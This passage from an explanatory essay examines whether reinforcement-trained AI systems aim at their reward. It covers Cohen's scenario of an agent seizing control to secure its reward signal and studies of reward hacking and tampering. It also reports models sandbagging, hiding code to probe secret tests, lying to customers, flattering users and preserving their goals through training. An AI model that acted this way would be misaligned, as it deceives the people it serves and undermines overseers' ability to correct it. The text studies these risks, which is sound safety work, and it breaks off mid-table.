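The paper experiment is therefore conclusive only for an agent whose task is to predict and maximise the number it receives. An agent that treated the number as a possibly false report could interpret the 1 on the paper as false and the number on the box as correct. The theorem implies that it could not confirm this from the reward signal alone. Cohen and colleagues' point about data holds for both agents, but only the agent that maximises the received number has a reason to keep holding up the paper.

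### Securing the signal for ever

Once the agent has settled on the camera hypothesis, its best plan is to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible. A sheet of paper with a 1 on it works only until somebody removes it, so the agent has to prevent anything, including people, from interrupting the signal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the same route to maximal reward, in which an agent takes over the world and neutralises every intelligent threat to its dominance.

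One interviewer objected that an agent clever enough for this could rewrite its own code, which would be much easier than conquering the world. Cohen answered that if the agent set its reward to the maximum inside the computer and did nothing else, its operators would notice and shut it down the next day, so it would still have to secure the computer.

The agent also never reaches a point where it has done enough. Cohen imagines that it has only a one-in-a-million chance of losing maximal reward over the next million years. If more effort would cut that to one in ten million, the agent makes the effort, because its algorithm gives it no reason to save effort. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera. More energy can always reduce those risks a little further. They conclude that people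 would be competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and that if it won, people would have none left to live on.

This outcome is much more extreme than Russell's, and it depends on the agent caring about the distant future almost as much as about today. In the break-even calculation, it corresponds to a huge T, a γ very close to 1 and a p above q.

The box stands in for a human, and the choice of hypothesis matters more when a person gives the reward. Suppose a woman types in how satisfied she is. The agent could take its reward to be her satisfaction, the number she types, or the number the computer records. If it is her satisfaction, Cohen thinks seizing power would be a poor strategy, since she might well be unhappy about it. If it is the number she types, the agent can force her to type a 1. If it is the recorded number, the agent can ignore her keyboard and needs only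 to stop her interfering. Russell's claim that the machine controls its raters fits the second case best. Byrnes is similarly unsure what an AI motivated by button presses would do with power. It might force people to press the button, drug them into wanting to, or build a robot to press it.

### Six assumptions and the objections to them

Cohen and colleagues base their conclusion on six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents. Cohen concedes that several of these assumptions can fail, and he has designed agents for which they do.

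1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human. The main objection is that a trained agent may never ask where its reward comes from, because it may not be trying to get reward. Cohen replies with an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and has 50 attempts at each. To do really well, it must work out what scores points in a new game, test its ideas and then exploit the answer. In his view, that amounts to pursuing reward whatever one calls it. The reply is strongest for agents that must learn new goals on the job, and weaker for those that do one familiar task.

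2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. With only five rewards left and one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other, for instance, it would not bother with an experiment. But capable agents need not plan in this way. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible, and so avoids doing anything radically new. He accepts the counterexample but thinks that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce rational planners unless someone deliberately builds something else.

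3. The agent is not strongly biased from the start against the camera hypothesis. Chess is the obvious counterexample. "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one that includes the planet Earth and a computer simulating a game, so a chess program would never bother to test the alternative. Cohen agrees, and this matches Russell's explanation of why AlphaGo is safe. He replies that an agent doing useful work in the world must already understand computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to what it knows.

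4. The experiment is possible and costs little. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because the experiment would use up much of the time that matters to it. It also fails for an agent that receives no rewards after training, which has nothing to test the hypotheses against. Cohen grants both points. He regards long-term planning as the default, however, and expects agents that no longer see rewards to be of limited use where they have to learn as they go. A brilliant agent, he adds, can usually think of a cheap experiment.

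5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. In this case the achievement is gaining enough power to secure the reward. The interviewers pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, but thinks that an agent able to talk to people outside its computer would have ways to gain power if it was advanced enough. He does describe a set-up in which the assumption would probably fail. The agent and its rater share a sealed room, the agent can only display text, and it cares about no reward that comes after the door opens.

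6. The agent can probably beat a weaker one in a contest if winning is possible. Here the contest is over energy and infrastructure. People might enlist other advanced AIs as guards, which would make the contest less one-sided. Cohen replies that guards with the same flaw would want to secure their own rewards, so the agent could offer them all maximal reward for ever, and they would have no reason to refuse. If people rewarded one AI for thwarting another, he thinks the balance would be unstable, like two basketball players whose shots must collide above the hoop every time. His reply does not cover guards that care only about the next few rewards, since an offer of reward for ever would be worth little to them.

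The conclusion follows only if all six assumptions are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. These figures are only illustrative, and the assumptions are probably not independent, since a more capable agent is more likely to satisfy several of them together.

Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents that are advanced but unable to take over. If such an agent did anything that looked bad, people would turn it off, so it would get more reward by behaving well. The argument therefore predicts that a weak agent will behave well whether or not a stronger successor will seize its reward, and years of honest work by weaker systems would be compatible with either outcome.

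## Do trained systems aim at their reward?

Cohen's agent holds up the paper because it already seeks reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not generally produce networks that seek reward. If he is right, premise 1 is false for most trained systems. An interviewer on Hear This Idea raised Turner's objection with Cohen, quoting its slogan that reward "is not the optimization target".

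### How reward changes a network

Turner's objection starts from what a training program does with the number. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, the program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after each action:

change in weights = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here r is the reward signal for taking action a in state s, b is a running average of recent rewards, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more probable. The program moves the weights in that direction if r is above b and in the opposite direction if r is below b. The network itself need not represent the reward.

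Suppose a robot collects litter, and its owner presses a button that gives it a reward of 1 each time it bins a can. The robot stops for a can with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is a single adjustable weight. At x = 0, this probability is 50%. The robot stops, bins the can and earns 1, which is 0.5 above its recent average. With a learning rate α of 1, x rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that the robot stops for the next can rises to about 56%.

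After many such steps, the robot bins nearly every can. Training has strengthened whatever was going on inside it when it succeeded, probably something like recognising a can and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so training did not strengthen such thoughts.

On Turner's account, a robot that discovers what the button does has no particular reason to press it. If the robot has come to care about litter, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press again and the cans would stay on the ground. Many people avoid an addictive drug for the same reason, although they know it would feel intensely rewarding. Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real robot could survive.

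Turner sets a demanding test for what he calls a reward optimiser. The system must reliably choose getting reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. The litter robot would pass if it preferred a dirty street with the reward button pressed to a clean street without a press.

The objection does not apply to systems designed to maximise reward. Turner agrees that Hutter's AIXI would seize its reward, and Russell assumes that his AlphaGo++ is a maximiser too. People disagree about how many practical algorithms belong in this group. The writer Gwern holds that a broad range of them do target reward, and *when is reward ever the optimization target* starts from that view. Part of the disagreement is about programs such as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which search through possible futures while they run, whereas REINFORCE only adjusts a network after it has acted.

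### Can a system excel at getting reward without trying?

Cohen doubts that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. His example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another partly supports this view. The agent has to judge how it is doing from something on the screen, and Cohen uses "reward" for any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. For a personal assistant, that observation might be hearing its user say that an answer was perfect. The assistant has to keep listening for such remarks to learn what this user wants, and it could get more of them by interfering with its own microphone.

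His reply works best for feedback the system can see. In RLHF, the score goes to the training program and the language model usually doesn't see it, so the model cannot experiment on its score as Cohen's agent does with the paper. A coding agent is closer to his example, since it runs tests, reads the results and tries again.

Cohen also says that describing a chess program as wanting to win is equivalent to describing it as believing that reward comes from winning. He prefers the second description because it draws attention to the program's strong initial bias towards one theory of reward. He expects a chess program to have this bias, but does not expect it in a system that does useful work in the world.

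Evolution gives Turner's side a well-known counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Selecting for something therefore does not guarantee creatures that aim at it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and learns only from what has actually happened, so it has not had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm with a good model of the world could foresee such a change and correct its policy in advance. This answer is a forecast about better algorithms and does not settle what current ones produce.

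There is more reason to expect trained systems to aim at reward when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader scores 95% of tasks as the developers intended, giving good work a 1, but gives good work a 0 on the other 5%. A model that always does good work averages 0.95, while a model that works out what the grader rewards averages 1, so training favours the second. But a model that has learned a separate trick for each of the grader's mistakes also averages 1, without any concept of a grader. If the grader makes no mistakes, all three models earn the same reward, so training favours none of them.

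Training a model in varied environments makes it harder for the model to learn a separate trick for each one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so they expect further training to make models more likely to find this general strategy. Such arguments are still mostly qualitative, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

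In 2025 Turner wrote that he considered reward optimisers more likely than he had before, although he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce one spontaneously. In 2022 he had thought that a network could hardly learn to pursue reward early in training, because it would not yet know what reward was. But language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before they receive any reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

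### Three ways to please a rater

High ratings alone do not show why a system earns them. Three versions of the flight-booking assistant could be equally popular with customers but behave differently when circumstances change. The first plans how to get thumbs-up ratings. The second has cheerful habits that training strengthened, and ratings play no part in its planning. The third has another goal, such as keeping its present values, and pleases customers so that the developers will not retrain it.

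| Change in circumstances | Plans for ratings | Has pleasing habits | Has another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that customers now reward bluntness | Becomes blunt | Stays cheerful | Becomes blunt |
| Ratings and retraining stop for good | Has no reason to please | Stays cheerful | Pursues its own goal |
| It finds a way to control the rater | Uses it if this brings more reward | Ignores it, unless training strengthened something similar | Uses it if this serves its goal |

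Russell's argument describes the assistant that plans for ratings, and the break-even calculation applies to it unchanged.

Premise 1 is false for the assistant with pleasing habits, so Russell's conclusion does not follow for it. It can still do harm, since trial and error can teach it to mislead customers without planning to. But it would not invent a new way of controlling them just because an opportunity appeared. The danger is roughly limited to behaviour that training has strengthened and similar behaviour.

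The assistant whose goal is something other than reward may seek control for a reason Russell does not give. Turner allows that an AI might seize its reward button to stop anyone from using it to change its values, which he regards as seeking power, not reward. Raising the reward for honest work gives less protection against this assistant. In the earlier calculation, a reward of 0.9 a round for honest work was enough to deter a signal maximiser, but this assistant does not value the reward itself. It compares its chances of reaching its own goal with and without control.

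Højmark and colleagues call the assistant that plans for ratings a *terminal* reward-seeker, because it seeks reward for its own sake, and the assistant with another goal an *instrumental* one. Both adjust their behaviour to what they believe the grader rewards, so an experiment that changes this belief can distinguish either one from the assistant with pleasing habits, but can't distinguish the two from each other.

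### What models know about their graders

A system can adjust to its grader only if it knows that it has one, as premise 3 requires. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a stretch of training for o3, a reasoning model that writes out its thoughts before it answers. The company was training the model to solve hard problems and had not yet begun safety training. The researchers searched the written reasoning for what they call metagaming, which means thoughts about grading or oversight that aren't part of the task's scenario.

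Metagaming became more common in tests of the model's honesty and in difficult engineering problems. In the honesty tests and similar evaluations, the share of samples in which the model remarked that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

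In one test, the model is asked to fill in a private survey that will decide its future powers, then give a copy to a safety board that may deny it those powers. In one run, the model considered which answer would "maximize final reward". It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In other runs, it came to use terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was judging it. It also sometimes searched its working environment for a grading program.

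Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. Between the end of this stretch and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model learned that a high score would prevent its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as scoring badly on purpose, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the log test results improved because the model's motives did or because it stopped writing down some of its thoughts.

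Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from inside the networks, reported in Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been raising its reward.

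Models also adapt their behaviour to how their work is checked. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests.

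Premise 3 therefore holds for at least some current models. The graders they reason about are often programs, such as software tests, whereas Russell's rater is a person. But a model that understands automated graders could probably work out how human graders work too, since its training text describes both.

### Changing what a model believes

Thinking about a grader is different from working for it. A model might mention the grader in passing and then do what it would have done anyway. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured whether behaviour followed. Their method has four steps:

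1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be the users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks.
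4. They subtract the rate of the behaviour in the copy whose grader dislikes it from the rate in the copy whose grader likes it.

A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader. The researchers included an opposing authority because, in early trials, a model that read only about one authority's taste in programming style tended to assume that the others shared it, so following the grader looked the same as serving the user. They used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because models can recognise a stated conflict as a test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was shown such a conflict, it treated it as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

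The researchers checked the method by training three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during the part of training that OpenAI had studied for metagaming. In the most striking test, the model has explicitly promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can complete its task only by lying. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

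| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Preferences swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Fixed habits cannot explain the late version's behaviour, because both copies had the same habits before they read the documents. The early and late versions are harder to compare. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they repeatedly mentioned honesty.

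Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the AI sided with the grader over users or leadership more often as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The trend was stronger in some sets of tasks than in others.

These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model work for its grader against its developers. They come from versions of o3 without safety training, and they cannot show whether the model valued the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. They also don't meet Turner's test, since a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task still finishes the task. Russell predicts that a capable system would try to control its grader, but this model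 obeyed its grader and made no attempt to control it.

### Training that pays for cheating

Training can also directly reward cheating, known as reward hacking, for example when a model passes a software test by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat this way. On average, belief about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating models' behaviour by 86 points. Learning to cheat on tests had apparently made the models more sensitive to graders in general.

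In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related effect in production training, which companies use for their real products. Models that learned to cheat during this training also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such models treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Developers can partly prevent the bad behavior from spreading by changing the training prompts to reduce the conflict between what they ask for and what they reward.

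OpenAI ran two of Anthropic's tests on o3 from the stretch of training described above and found no misaligned behaviour. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding because successful cheating had stayed very rare in that training. Together, the results suggest that the spread of misaligned behaviour depends on successful cheating, and that reinforcement learning can make a model think about graders without such cheating.

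Neither study required a model to alter its own reward. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, then placed them where they could edit the code that calculated their reward. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view, because the models almost always passed up an available way to get more reward. But training had never rewarded editing that code, so even the few cases show that milder cheating can occasionally lead to reward tampering. The models were also much weaker than today's.

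Tampering becomes far more common when it takes no effort. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles. They compared three arrangements:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an external measure of accuracy sets its reward.
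- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade for itself is its reward.

On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade arrangement rose to nearly 1, the maximum, while its accuracy was only about 0.05. In the Control arrangement, both were about 0.20. Llama's grade for itself exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and by about 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade brought no reward, so more than half of the exaggeration occurred without any reward for it. The excess was smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but it still got about 75% of the sums right.

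Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is the best policy in such a set-up if it is always available and always yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields at most q < 1. Replacing a single honest step with manipulation then increases the reward by at least 1 − q, whatever the discount factor. In the earlier break-even calculation, this is an attempt at control that takes no time (k = 0) and cannot fail (p = 1), so it yields more reward than honest work from the first round.

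The proof concerns what an ideal maximiser would do, and the experiment does not show that the models reasoned like one. The models were trained with REINFORCE, which makes any output more frequent if high reward follows it. A high self-grade always brought high reward, so this reinforcement alone could explain why the models inflated their grades. The experimenters also gave the models control of their reward, so the models did not have to find a way to control it or take that control from anyone.

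### A model that reasons about being trained

In a case from October 2026, the language model GLM-5.3 reasoned about how training could shape later behavior. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe the case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, having found it while reading transcripts of routine tests. The model occasionally considered that developers might train future models on its present output. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests where it appeared did not mention training or future models.

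They call this *update-aware reasoning*. Their best guess is that it grew out of elaborate metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted it to have.

A model that reasons this way treats reward much as Turner describes it, as something that changes a network, rather than as something to seek for its own sake. It has a reason to care about its ratings even if it doesn't value them, because they help determine what it will become. If it could influence its raters, it might do so to protect its goals. Whether that was dangerous would depend partly on what those goals were.

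Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals that developers do not want. A model could behave well throughout training to keep its goals from being changed, then pursue them afterward.

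## Misleading and flattering the rater

GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training, but a system can learn to mislead or flatter its raters without doing so. This can happen whenever its answers vary and training makes the highly rated ones more frequent. Misleading a rater changes what she sees, and flattering her changes how she feels when she judges the answer.

### How trial and error finds a lie

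The flight-booking assistant's customers cannot see when the booking tool has failed. Suppose the assistant reports the error in 98% of these cases and, by chance, confirms a non-existent booking in the other 2%. Customers give a thumbs-up to 20% of the honest reports and 80% of the false confirmations. The developers then retrain the assistant to imitate the answers that earned a thumbs-up. Because a false confirmation is four times as likely to earn one, the odds of a false confirmation quadruple with each round of retraining.

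| Rounds of retraining | Share of false confirmations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 95% |

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. The assistant in this example ends up lying to almost everyone even if premises 1 and 3 of Russell's argument are both false, meaning that it neither aims at the reward signal nor knows where the signal comes from.

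The same mechanism limits what such a system can learn, because training can only strengthen answers that the system already gives occasionally. The system can quite easily produce a single false sentence by chance, but it will almost never produce a ten-step blackmail plot in which only the last step is rewarded.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) work out where this training leads if nothing stops it. In their model, a system's behaviour produces a sequence of events s with a true total reward G(s). The rater sees only part of the sequence, such as the assistant's messages. She forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the sequence by the total reward she expects given that belief, G_obs(s).

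Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. Given unlimited ratings, it therefore learns G_obs in place of G, and favours the policy π with the highest average of G_obs, called J_obs(π). The developers wanted the policy with the highest average of G, called J(π). Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes in each direction:

- overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

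With a bar for the average under a policy, they define two faults relative to the truly best policy π*:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The rater overestimates the system's work more, and the system scores better.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The rater underestimates the work less, but the work is worse.

The flight assistant can show both faults. Suppose a booked ticket is worth 1 to the customer, knowing she has no ticket is worth 0, and wrongly believing she has one is worth −1. After a successful booking, the assistant can also attach a record of every step, which it cannot fake but which takes time she values at 0.3 to read. A trusting customer thinks a confirmation without the record is 90% likely to be genuine, so she values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A wary customer thinks it is only 40% likely to be genuine,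 so she values it at −0.2.

| What happens | True reward | As it looks to a trusting customer | As it looks to a wary customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking fails, assistant reports it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Booking fails, assistant confirms it | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Booking succeeds, bare confirmation | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Booking succeeds, confirmation with full record | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When a booking fails and the customer is trusting, training favours deceptive inflation, in which the assistant falsely confirms the booking. The false confirmation looks 0.8 better to her than an honest report but is actually 1 worse, so her overestimate of the reward rises from 0 to 1.8. The assistant has no reason to lie to a wary customer, but when a booking succeeds, training favours overjustification, in which the assistant buries her in records. Her underestimate falls from 1.2 to 0, but the true reward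 also falls, from 1 to 0.7. Making customers more suspicious therefore replaces one fault with the other. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem says that at least one of the faults must occur whenever the best-looking policy is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The proof uses the fact that J_obs − J equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ for any policy. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must rise, which requires Ē⁺ to rise or Ē⁻ to fall. The proof does not refer to what the system knows or intends.

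The model assumes a rater who never works out how the system behaves. A customer who knew that the assistant confirms every booking would ignore its confirmations. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for a perfect reasoner who knows the policy exactly, though they consider such a rater unrealistic.

They also tried to repair the training by giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and what she would believe. In three of four small simulated cases, the algorithm found the best policy where standard RLHF had not. It failed in a case where an agent could install software with its error messages switched off. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether the messages are on or off, so her feedback doesn't show how much she would mind the hidden errors.

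### Convincing wrong answers

A rater who has all the evidence in front of her may still lack the time to go through it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training exploits this, using real people as judges. They set language models two kinds of task:

- **Reading questions.** The model picks one of two answers to a question about a long story and argues for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had the story and three minutes per question.
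- **Programming.** The model writes a program to solve a hard problem. The raters were 10 students with experience in the programming language Python, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

The researchers trained the models with RLHF, using automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the reading questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that raters mostly write a few simple tests. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and earned more for being right.

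| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't slacking. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and they argued more consistently. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer obvious slips. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests,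 while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem.

How far the result applies to ordinary RLHF is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Carroll also co-led the experiment with the simulated flight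 customers.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they removed the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original effect also depended on the older model or on other details. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task. The original study's first author told them that the story was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

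The trained models' arguments did fool the raters, and that is still a real finding about people. But the reading experiment is weak evidence that a normal training run would produce such arguments, because its model had almost no honest way to score higher.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. Besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

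In an early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said the added signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

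The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. Trials of this kind count thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model that has learned to win those ratings will tend to do well in such a trial, so the trial was a poor safeguard against flattery.

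In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should penalise compliments that users later regret, but it could also reward slower kinds of influence, which immediate ratings never capture.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings makes the model agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (February 2026) formalises this explanation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result: whether RLHF increases or decreases agreement depends on the covariance, in the model before RLHF, between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward. To a first approximation, the result therefore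 predicts more agreement whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and these score 0.2 higher. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.5), or about 1.5, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to about 60%.

Whether raters prefer agreement depends on who they are and what the user has said. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human ratings. For each collection, they took the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters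 from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with true claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence against the usual explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after the preference stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models had apparently picked up most of the habit from the text and the example conversations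 they imitated.

That result weakens the case that ratings cause sycophancy in general. It is less relevant to the GPT-4o update, because these three models learned from fixed datasets of compared answers, not from their own users' thumbs-up ratings.

Models are still sycophantic by default. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. On one set of opinion questions, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing it towards a wrong answer, its accuracy was 59.6%. Instructing it to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, so it could have kept to the right answer in many of the cases where it gave way.

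Naveed and Fain also had about 400 people use different versions of the model to discuss politics or improve an email. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the default. Using those ratings as rewards would push the model away from the more accurate behaviour. But versions told to be more flattering than the default did not earn significantly higher ratings, so the pressure towards flattery may level off near the level current models have already reached.

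Giving a model more information about the user makes it more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Developers can reduce sycophancy, but they may overcorrect. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising.

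### Targeting the users who can be swayed

A user's profile helps a model agree with that user, and it can also help the model identify users who will reward behavior worse than agreement. Williams and colleagues studied this in the same project as the flight-booking experiment, which was one of the project's four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
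| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Flight booking | The booking tool fails out of the customer's sight | To lie about the booking or talk her out of it |
| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals her politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

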